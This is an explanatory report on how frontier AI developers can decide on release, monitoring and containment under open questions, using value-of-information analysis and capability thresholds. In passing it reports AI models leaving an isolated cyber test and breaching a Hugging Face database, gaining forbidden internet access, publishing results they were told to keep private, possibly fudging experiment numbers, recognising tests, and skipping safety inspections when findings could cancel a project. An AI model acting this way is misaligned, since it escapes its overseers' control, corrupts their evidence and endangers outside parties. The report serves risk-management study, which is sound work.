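# Which unresolved questions about an AI model should change decisions on release, monitoring and containment

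## The decisions developers make and the unknowns they face

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have to decide several times in a model's life whether to continue with it, who may use it and under what restrictions, always with some questions unanswered. An open question is something about a model that the available evidence does not settle, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish or whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. An open question is decision-relevant if at least one plausible answer would change which action is best. Many open questions do not affect what the developer should do.

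### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's practice, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division fits other developers well enough, and each stage involves different decisions.

In training, a model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. The developer then refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. At this stage the model already writes and runs code, and sometimes uses tools that connect to other computers. The developer therefore has to decide whether to continue or pause a training run, and how to contain the model, meaning how to limit what it can reach or affect, for example by using isolated computers without internet access. OpenAI faced both decisions in August 2026.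 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused certain work in which models could run code or reach the internet, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped work on an upcoming model, Astra, until that work had moved to more secure systems. In September, after a model in training obtained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny it, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

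Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before any release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. Staff can also use a model heavily. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, called Model 2 and more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, that company researchers were using to write software and automate engineering. Such work feeds into the next model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a model could spoil experiments subtly, by fudging some numbers or hiding an inconvenient result.

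*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the research literature, found far less public information about companies' decisions to deploy models internally than about releases. It cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal governance for internal deployment. That suspicion does not hold for every company, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that comes before internal deployment.

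External deployment, or release, means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. A developer can release a model in stages, first to red-teamers (people it asks to attack or misuse the model to find weaknesses), then to trusted partners, and later more widely. It can also limit how many requests each user can send. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions all of these measures. A developer can still change or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it cannot get them back.

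Five decisions recur through all of this, and a developer can answer each of them differently at each stage.

| Decision | Training | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to go on | Continue, slow or pause the run | Open the model to staff, wait, or pull it back | Release, delay or withdraw |
| Who gets access | The teams that train and test it | A few essential teams, or the whole company | Outside testers, partners, customers, the public |
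| Which abilities to restrict | Filter dangerous material out of the data; train the model to refuse | Block certain actions; limit who may use versions without refusals | Refusals, filters on requests and answers, usage limits |
| How closely to monitor | Sample the records afterwards, or watch live | Check some activity, or all use of tools | Look for misuse across many accounts |
| What the model may reach | Isolated computers, with or without internet access | Selected code and systems, or most of them | The tools and accounts that customers connect |

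Restricting an ability is harder than the table suggests. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering the training data can durably limit a model's knowledge of complex fields such as science and engineering, but does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, but determined users can often restore it. Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning and actions during use so that someone notices and stops harmful activity. It takes ongoing resources, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20% of compute.

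The stage of development also affects which dangers are pressing. Misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a serious concern only after a wide release, so a developer can leave that problem until closer to launch. The Frontier Model Forum considers some other dangers pressing much earlier, namely that a model might take unexpected actions on its own, deceive its testers, or have its weights stolen by a sophisticated adversary. Developers need to start studying these before release.

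### Four kinds of open question

Capability questions concern what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests suggested that Astra might meet the company's critical level for cyber ability, but did not establish that it did. Testers investigate such questions through elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right instructions or tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Small experiments can also miss a real effect because of statistical noise.

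Propensity questions concern what the model is inclined to do. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had pulled back an unreleased model which, among other incidents, had published its test results despite an instruction to keep them private. This showed that the model could disobey. It remained unclear how often it would, in what circumstances, and whether further training would stop the behavior or only make it rarer in tests.

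Developers may also not know whether their tests measured capability or propensity at all. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", an eval being a test of a model. The company's example is a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every such conversation gets an excellent score but fails the person who needed help. A less visible source of error is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Anthropic lists as one limit of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Doubts about the tests are especially troublesome because they can reopen questions about capability and propensity that seemed settled.

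Safeguard questions concern whether protections hold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, from refusal training to access limits. For example, Anthropic uses programs to screen conversations for help with biological weapons, and it pays outsiders to test whether a determined user can get past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* adds that the company built an automated attacker, compared it with the outsiders' findings from April to September 2026, and judged that it had met its goal of at least matching their combined findings. This is evidence that the search for weaknesses has improved, but some may remain unfound. Anthropic had also written that it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than its methods at the time could simulate. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models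 then in use from seven companies. A reasonable starting assumption is that a safeguard stops most people but not everyone.

One worry often contains several of these questions, and it helps to separate them because they require different evidence and often different people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an example, OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators. Under these agreements, Apollo Research examines whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

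### Safety policies, system cards, safety cases and sign-off

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published protocol for keeping severe risks from its most advanced models at an acceptable level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It usually appears at launch, so it explains a decision already made. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers borrowed the idea from older industries,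 and it may not transfer fully, because a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that relying on one may create a false sense of safety. Safety cases were still a goal in September 2026, when OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, called them "an aspirational north star".

Who signs off a release varies by company. When OpenAI updated its policy, it explained that an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work. The group then judges the remaining risk and recommends a course of action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The Frontier Model Forum favours the same separation between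 the people who test and the people who decide, so that testers can work without direct pressure from the project. The people who decide still feel that pressure, and they typically have to balance competing priorities and formally accept the remaining risk in their own names.

### Why developers can neither wait for every answer nor ignore the questions

Better evidence about a model takes longer to gather. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey gives rough estimates. Comparing a new model with an older one on automated tests takes days. Checking whether it supplies a particular skill that would-be attackers lack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Simulating a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it, requires so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model. Further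 training and better tools can also raise a model's abilities after testing ends, so there is no point at which every question is settled.

Delay also has a downside, because people who would have gained from a model go without it while the developer waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names medicine, science and poverty reduction among the benefits he expects from AI, though he runs Anthropic and so is not a neutral judge of its product's value. Competition further complicates the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Withholding a model prevents less harm when a comparable one is already available, though it usually still prevents some.

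Delay can still be a reasonable choice, but developers have to decide how long it should last. Anthropic slowed development of its new models by six weeks and will reassess in January, extending the delay if progress disappoints, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

Developers can answer some questions about a model only by observing it in use. The Frontier Governance Framework says that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns, better than testing beforehand. Harm that builds up over months of conversation will not appear in a test that lasts minutes. A small release that the developer can reverse is often a good way to learn about dangers that grow gradually, but it offers little protection against one that arrives suddenly and at full scale.

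Ignoring open questions is no better, because a developer that acts without an answer has in effect assumed one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test, one of them unreleased, had left their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The test relied on the isolation holding models of that ability, which was a safeguard question. After the breach and weeks of paused work, OpenAI concluded, according to IT之家, that isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

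A developer can also include its uncertainty in its estimate of the risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should add a safety margin to cover weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

When a developer has to decide with questions still open, it should first check whether answering a question could change any action available to it, since an answer that changes nothing is not worth a delay. It should then set the thresholds at which a result will trigger action, before anyone has seen the result and has reason to dispute it. While the question stays open, the developer needs an interim combination of limited release, monitoring and containment that is tolerable whatever the answer turns out to be. It also needs a plan for a bad answer, including the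 name of the person who can stop the model. When the evidence comes in, it has to review the decision, even if customers are already using the model.

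## How to test whether an open question matters

A developer can find out whether an open question matters to a decision before anyone tests the model. The developer needs a list of its possible actions, a list of the plausible answers to the question, and a rough estimate of how well each action would turn out under each answer.

### The steps

1. List the actions still available, such as releasing the model to everyone, releasing it to selected users, or holding it back.
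2. List the plausible answers to the question.
3. For each answer, find the action that would be best if that answer were true.
4. Compare those actions. If they are all the same, stop, because the question does not affect this decision.
5. If they differ, ask whether an answer can arrive before the developer has to decide.
6. If it can, ask whether the answer is worth its cost, including the cost of waiting.

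The list of actions needs the most care, since a question matters only if its answer could change what the developer does. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) consider it hopeless to look for the best of all possible actions. They expect the decision-maker to pick a few reasonable contenders by intuition and use calculation only to compare those.

The answers can be broad categories. If the developer would do the same thing whether a model solves 62% or 70% of a set of hacking problems, both results belong under one answer. An unlikely answer is still worth listing if overlooking it would do serious harm.

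The result holds for one decision only. Whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a weapon may not affect whether twenty engineers can use it in-house, but it may settle whether the public can. A developer therefore has to repeat the test at each stage, and a written record helps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a form for this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). On it, the decision-maker claims to understand enough for the decision and lists what he or she does not understand "and whether that matters". The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They have not yet tried the form's tests of what a decision-maker really understands.

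### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. The developer can release the model to the public, release it to selected users with restrictions, or hold it back. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Action | Ability absent (90%) | Ability present (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | +10 | −200 | −11 |
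| Restricted release | +6 | −5 | +4.9 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected result is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. For restricted release it is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.9, which makes restricted release the best action given what the developer knows now. General release would be best if the developer knew that the ability was absent, and holding would be best if it knew that the ability was present. The question is therefore decision-relevant, because either answer would change the best action.

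The points have to put very different benefits and harms on one scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe how a clinic director might do this for a new drug with unpleasant side effects. The director can measure everything in patients cured, and ask how much higher the cure rate would have to be to make the side effects acceptable. A developer can similarly ask how much benefit from a release would just make up for a given harm.

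The result also depends on whose harm the table counts. The table puts the loss at 200 points, but at a 10% chance, general release beats restricted release if the loss is below 41. A company that counted only its own losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers, could easily estimate the loss at under 41 points and release the model to everyone. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would leave out the harm to people outside the company, who would bear most of it.

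### What an answer is worth

The expected value of perfect information is the most that a complete and certain answer could add to the expected result. In the example, a developer with a certain answer would release generally in the 90% of cases where the ability is absent, gaining 10 points. It would hold in the rest, gaining nothing. Its expected result before hearing the answer is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points. Its expected result without the answer is 4.9, so perfect information is worth 4.1 points.

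Raiffa and Schlaifer give the general formula. Let *a* stand for an action, θ for the true answer, p(θ) for its probability, and u(*a*, θ) for the result of taking action *a* when θ is true. Then, adding up over all possible answers:

EVPI = Σ p(θ) · maxₐ u(*a*, θ) − maxₐ Σ p(θ) · u(*a*, θ)

In the first half of the formula, the developer learns the answer and then picks the best action. In the second half, it has to pick one action without knowing the answer. The difference is zero if a single action is best under every answer that could be true, so steps 1 to 4 amount to checking whether the difference is above zero.

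An often easier calculation gives the same number. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the opportunity loss of an action as the gap between its result and the result of the action that would have been best. Restricted release falls 4 points short if the ability is absent and 5 points short if it is present, so its expected opportunity loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. A developer can use this method without estimating the total value of any action, because effects that every action shares cancel out.

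In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard imagined buying the answer to a question from a clairvoyant. The most one would pay for that answer is an upper limit on the value of any real study of the question. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. In the release example, a developer can reject any study that costs more than 4.1 points without looking at its design.

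Real studies give imperfect answers. The expected value of sample information is what such a study adds on average, before anyone has seen its result. With *z* for the result of the study:

EVSI = Σ p(*z*) · maxₐ Σ p(θ | *z*) · u(*a*, θ) − maxₐ Σ p(θ) · u(*a*, θ)

Here p(θ | *z*) is the probability of an answer once the developer has seen the result. The developer finds the best action for each possible result, averages the expected values of those actions over the results, and subtracts the expected value of acting without the study. The study is worth running if the difference is greater than its cost. Health researchers also use these methods to identify where a medical decision needs further research (Ades, 2004).

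### When a relevant question does not justify a test

The sensitivity of a test for the dangerous ability is the share of models with the ability that it flags, and its specificity is the share of models without the ability that it clears. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss 20% of the models that have the ability and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't.

If 100 out of 1,000 models like this one have the ability, the test flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 90 of the other 900 by mistake and clears 810. So 80 of the 170 flagged models (47%) have the ability, compared with 20 of the 830 cleared models (2.4%).

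General release is better than restricted release only when the chance that the model has the ability is below 4/199, or about 2%. Holding is better than restricted release only when that chance is above 6/11, or about 55%. A chance of 47% is too low to justify holding, and 2.4% is too high to justify general release. Restricted release is therefore best whatever the test shows, so the test has no value for this decision.

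A test with 95% sensitivity and the same specificity misses only 5 of the 100 dangerous models. Of the 815 models it clears, 5 (0.6%) have the ability, so general release becomes the best choice for a cleared model. A flagged model has a 51% chance of having the ability, which still favours restricted release. The expected result rises from 4.9 to about 7.2, so this test is worth about 2.3 points before subtracting its cost.

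The test starts to have value at a sensitivity of about 83%, and each further percentage point adds about 0.2. Reducing false alarms would help much less. Even if a test with 80% sensitivity never flagged a harmless model, it would be worth only 0.4, because it would still miss too many dangerous models to justify general release.

Almost all the value of testing in this example depends on being able to trust a clean result, which is a practical reason to put effort into elicitation. Developers rarely know the sensitivity of their tests precisely, but they can still judge whether 83% is believable, which is easier than producing an exact figure.

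Waiting for a test result also reduces the benefit a developer can expect from the model. Suppose that benefits and harms build up evenly over the twelve months before a newer model replaces this one, and that the 95% test takes three months. A developer that holds the model back during the test can expect 5.4 points, only 0.5 more than from restricted release with no test. If it starts restricted release at once and runs the test alongside, it can expect 6.6. This works only if it can still change course when the result arrives, and if the harm does not come all at once in the first weeks. An answer that misses the deadline cannot help with this decision, though it may still help with the next one.

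*Sequential Decisions*, a set of slides on decision theory, gives a theorem that when an experiment costs nothing and its outcome might change the decision, it is strictly better to run the experiment before deciding. According to *The Value of Knowledge*, the theorem assumes that the experiment does not itself change the situation in any relevant way and that the same actions remain available afterwards.

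Testing a frontier model can cause harm, as the cyber test that led to the Hugging Face breach did. A rival's release during a test can also make holding back a model less useful. A developer should count both effects against running a test, even when the test is cheap.

### Large uncertainties that change nothing

The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to its importance. In the following table, the outcomes are the same as in the worked example, and only the chance that the model has the ability changes.

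| Chance that the ability is present | General release | Restricted release | Hold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0 | General release |
| 3% | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 10% | −11 | 4.9 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 30% | −53 | 2.7 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 60% | −116 | −0.6 | 0 | Hold |

Two experts who put the chance at 3% and 50% disagree enormously about the model but should recommend the same action, so the developer can act without settling their disagreement. If two others put it at 1% and 3%, one should favour general release and the other should oppose it. A study that separated 1% from 3% would therefore be far more useful to this decision than one that separated 3% from 50%, even though it would resolve a much smaller disagreement.

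Howard found the same effect for a company bidding on a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its costs could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning its costs would raise its expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then control whether it wins the contract and at what price.

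Knowing both would be worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The same can be true of questions about an AI model. Learning that a dangerous ability is present may not change the decision until the developer also learns that its safeguards fail, so dismissing two related questions one at a time can be a mistake.

### An experiment on whether AI models look before they act

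Developers already let models do engineering work on their own systems, so it matters whether a model would look for safety evidence before deciding to launch one. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests this by having a model play a manager who is about to launch an AI system, such as one that sorts emergency patients. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that fails loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

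The study has 900 scenarios across five fields. They vary the chance that an inspection reveals a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how severe such problems usually are, how the scenario presents the evidence, and the cost of inspection. That cost is either 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or a mandatory review that may cancel the project. Tafveez ran each scenario five times on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

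We can estimate what a careful decision-maker would do. If every problem that an inspection could find would otherwise cause a failure, inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. An inspection is therefore worth 15 points at a 10% chance of a problem, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. At 10%, it is worth buying for 10 points but not for 30, while at 70% it is worth buying at every price in the study. The probability should therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

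The chance of a problem had a rather small effect on how often most of the models inspected. When it rose from 10% to 70%, the share of runs with an inspection rose from 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5, from 60% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 40% to 53% for o3. Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected.

Severity had a much stronger effect. When the problem was the mildest one, o3 inspected in 15% of runs, compared with 89% for the most severe. This is roughly consistent with the relevance test, because finding the mildest problem, a documentation error that nobody had to fix before launch, would change nothing. Opus 4.8 still inspected in 85% of runs with the mildest problem, which was wasteful whenever inspecting lowered its score. However, severity may not explain the whole difference, because the most severe problem was also of a different kind, a bias against a protected group.

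The models' explanations were not a reliable guide to their choices. Tafveez changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the cost led the models to inspect in 91% to 100% of these cases. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% had less effect, changing the decision in 9% of cases for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its explanations but usually did not act on it. Anyone who relies on a model's recommendation about a release should check whether it changes when the probabilities do.

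A threat to the project could also make a model less likely to inspect for problems. When inspection was free and had no further consequences, all four models always inspected. When a finding would oblige the model to fix the problem, which might delay or cancel the project, o3 inspected in only 40% of runs. This rate rose to 86% when Tafveez removed the threat of delay or cancellation but kept the duty to fix the problem. Once models had seen a problem that called for halting, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases, so the main weakness was in deciding whether to inspect.

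These exercises were short and artificial, and they offered the inspection openly and supplied all the numbers. In real work, a model would first have to notice that evidence was missing, which is probably harder. The study also tested no people, so it cannot show whether managers at AI companies would do better.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Raiffa and Schlaifer argued in 1961 that people who decide under uncertainty weigh the possibilities whether or not they write down numbers, and that without a formal method their decisions remain "essentially arbitrary". They were answering a complaint similar to one a sceptic could make here, that nobody knows whether the chance of a dangerous ability is 10% and that the calculation only makes a guess look scientific. They added that a responsible decision-maker's judgments usually rest on substantial evidence.

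That last point is weaker for frontier AI than for the business problems they had in mind. A manufacturer has records of thousands of earlier batches, while a developer may face an ability that no earlier model had. Their reply does show that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing, but the guess may be a poor one.

Break-even analysis makes the decision depend less on the guessed probability. The developer finds the probability at which the best action changes, then asks only whether the true probability is probably above or below it. In the example, the developer only has to defend the claim that the chance is between 2% and 55%, which is much easier than defending 10%. It can treat the size of the loss the same way. At a 10% chance, any loss above 41 points rules out general release, so the developer doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 100 or 500.

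If the estimates fall on both sides of a break-even point, the developer can choose an action that does well across the range. In the table above, restricted release is never more than about 2 points worse than the best action, whether the chance is 1% or 60%. Holding loses 7.9 points if the chance is 1%, and general release is 116 points worse than holding if it is 60%. A developer that cannot settle the probability therefore has good reason to choose restricted release.

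This differs from choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would always favour holding, since every release in the example can lose something. A developer that followed it would never release anything, however small the risk.

Robust choice also has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which estimates to take seriously, and a person who wants a particular result can widen or narrow the range to get it. Caution also means giving up a small benefit with every model, so a developer that always chooses restricted release may lose a lot of benefit over several years.

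Most importantly, restricted release looks robust only because the table assumes that it limits the loss to 5 points. The loss could be far larger if selected users could share their access or if the restrictions were easy to get around. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability, holding is the better choice once the loss under restricted release exceeds 54 points. The developer may then learn more from testing its restrictions than from further testing the model's abilities.

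### When one loss outweighs everything else

Another objection is that a sufficiently terrible outcome dominates the sum whatever else is in the table. If the loss from general release were 20,000 points instead of 200, the break-even chance would fall from about 2% to about 0.02%. With a starting estimate of 10%, a test with 90% specificity would then need a sensitivity above 99.8% to justify general release. Probably no current test of a frontier model could be shown to be that sensitive.

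The calculation is still useful here because it shows that no realistic test of the model's abilities will justify general release. The developer should stop paying for tests with that aim and can instead look for safeguards that make the loss smaller or less likely. The break-even point also shows how strong the evidence for general release would have to be. Anyone who still wants general release has to explain why they believe the chance is below 1 in 5,000.

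The advice becomes less reliable when several actions could lead to the extreme loss. Suppose restricted release has a 1% chance of leading to the same disaster if the ability is present. Its loss is then 200 instead of 5, its expected result falls to −14.6, and holding becomes best. But holding may not be perfectly safe either, since a thief could steal the model or a less careful company could get ahead. If every action carries a tiny chance of an enormous loss, the ranking depends on differences between tiny chances that nobody can estimate. Break-even analysis then produces numbers that nobody can compare with evidence, and no action does well across the whole range.

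Raiffa and Schlaifer's method of putting costs and benefits on one scale assumes that each additional unit matters about equally over the whole range of outcomes. This is reasonable for the number of patients a drug cures, but much less so for a catastrophe that a society might not recover from. A sensible alternative is to set a ceiling on the acceptable chance of such a catastrophe, rule out every action that exceeds it, and use the calculation only to choose among the remaining actions. This still requires estimating a small probability, but it prevents a large benefit from justifying a risk above the ceiling.

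Neither method helps with an answer that nobody listed. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the essay *Value of Information*, notes that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model of the problem is complete and unbiased. When that model is incomplete or biased, identifying the options can be harder than choosing among them, and it is difficult to predict what research will find before doing any. A developer that listed only "the model passes" and "the model fails" as outcomes of a cyber test would have had no row for a model that leaves the test and attacks another company. Developers should therefore ask people outside the project which outcomes are missing from the table, and prefer actions they can reverse if one of those people turns out to be right.

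## How to set evaluation thresholds that lead to action

A capability threshold links a test result to an action the developer chose in advance. A complete threshold has six parts: a way the model could cause harm, the level of ability it would need to do so, a proxy test for that ability, a score that triggers action, the action required, and a deadline. If any part is missing, the threshold is unlikely to change what anyone does.

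### How to build a threshold

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a small criminal group break into company networks. The group has to choose a victim, get into its network, steal data and collect a ransom. The developer first looks for the step that currently holds such groups back, because help with a step they already manage adds little danger. If they lack skilled hackers, the ability that matters is carrying out a whole intrusion without expert help.

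Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this order. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could produce them, and identifies the abilities that would enable each scenario. Meta treats high-skill and low-skill attackers separately.

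The level of ability also needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives with known biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. For new weapons of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing the model's help to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it, find a small difference every time, and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

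Breaking into real companies would be a crime, so the developer in the example builds 50 simulated networks for the model to attack. Its experts judge that a model which succeeds on 60% of them would give a criminal group serious help. The trigger has to be well below 60%, because the measured score could understate the danger in several ways:

- Testers may not have found the best way to use the model. Better tools and instructions might add 10 points.
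- Abilities may grow before the developer can respond. If scores rise by 3 points a month, tests take place every three months and new safeguards take two months to build, this adds 15 points.
- With only 50 networks, bad luck could make the measured score about 10 points too low.

Subtracting all of this from 60% gives a trigger of 25%. This is cautious because everything is unlikely to go wrong at once, but missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than adding safeguards too early.

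A developer that finds the trigger too low can justify a higher one by preparing. If it builds the safeguards in advance, tests every month and uses 200 networks, the margin for growth falls to 3 points and the margin for luck to about 6, so the trigger rises to 41%.

Google's "alert thresholds" are similarly supposed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer they provide. Choosing the size of that buffer is difficult. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one field were not designed to establish its policy's "6x scaling buffer", a margin for growth in model scale. Anthropic could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities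 improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

The action a threshold triggers should be specific enough that an outsider could check whether it happened. For example, "Do not release the model until outside testers have spent two weeks trying to get past its refusals" is much better than "Strengthen safeguards", which is too vague.

Tight deadlines can reduce the quality of tests. The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, partly because its teams were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The extension is understandable, but a longer interval needs a larger margin. In the example, moving from three months to six would lower the trigger from 25% to 16%.

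### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A test that is easier than the real task can rule a danger out. A model that cannot break into a poorly defended practice network almost certainly cannot break into a well-defended real one, provided the testers drew out its full ability. A model that succeeds may still fail against a real network, where defenders notice intruders and respond. OpenAI uses some of its automated tests this way. A high score does not establish that a model has reached a threshold, so OpenAI also considers attacks by human experts and more expensive outside tests.

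Showing that a model has a dangerous ability requires a test about as hard as the real task. Many models will pass an easier test but fail the hard one, perhaps only because of weak elicitation, or will pass the easier test before anyone has built a hard one. In either case, the developer doesn't know whether the model has the ability.

Tests also stop being useful once they are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Once every new model passes an easy test, running it again cannot change any decision. The developer then needs a harder test. Until one is available, the developer should assume that it cannot rule out the danger.

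In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because it met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered, without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

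Weak elicitation is most dangerous when a developer uses a test to rule out a capability. In the 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A tester who allows only one attempt could therefore call the model harmless even though an attacker who made 100 attempts would probably succeed.

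Meta assigns risk levels with "maximum elicitation in mind", giving the model the supporting tools available in the planned release. It typically tests a version without safety measures, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Google also accounts for outsiders who try harder than its own testers, except in AI research. There, it does not expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence.

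A good threshold has two scores and a default for results between them. Below the lower score, the developer continues as planned, and above the upper one, it applies the safeguards. For results in between, a reasonable default is to treat the model as having the ability being tested unless a specified test shows otherwise by a set date. This gives the people who want to release the model a reason to get the test done well and on time. Without a default, whoever has more power in the company tends to get their way when a result is unclear.

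### How the main policies handle unclear results

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well. A Critical finding can therefore affect a training run months before anyone plans a release. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face breach, so these terms may change.

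OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the European Union's code of practice, gives this as an example of the safety margins the code expects developers to include. The example is useful, but it describes past practice, and OpenAI puts no figure on the margin.

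Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a pledge to pause, which the company has since dropped. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, lists Anthropic's own plans for each threshold beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which call for a strong argument that a model is safe. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. It also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

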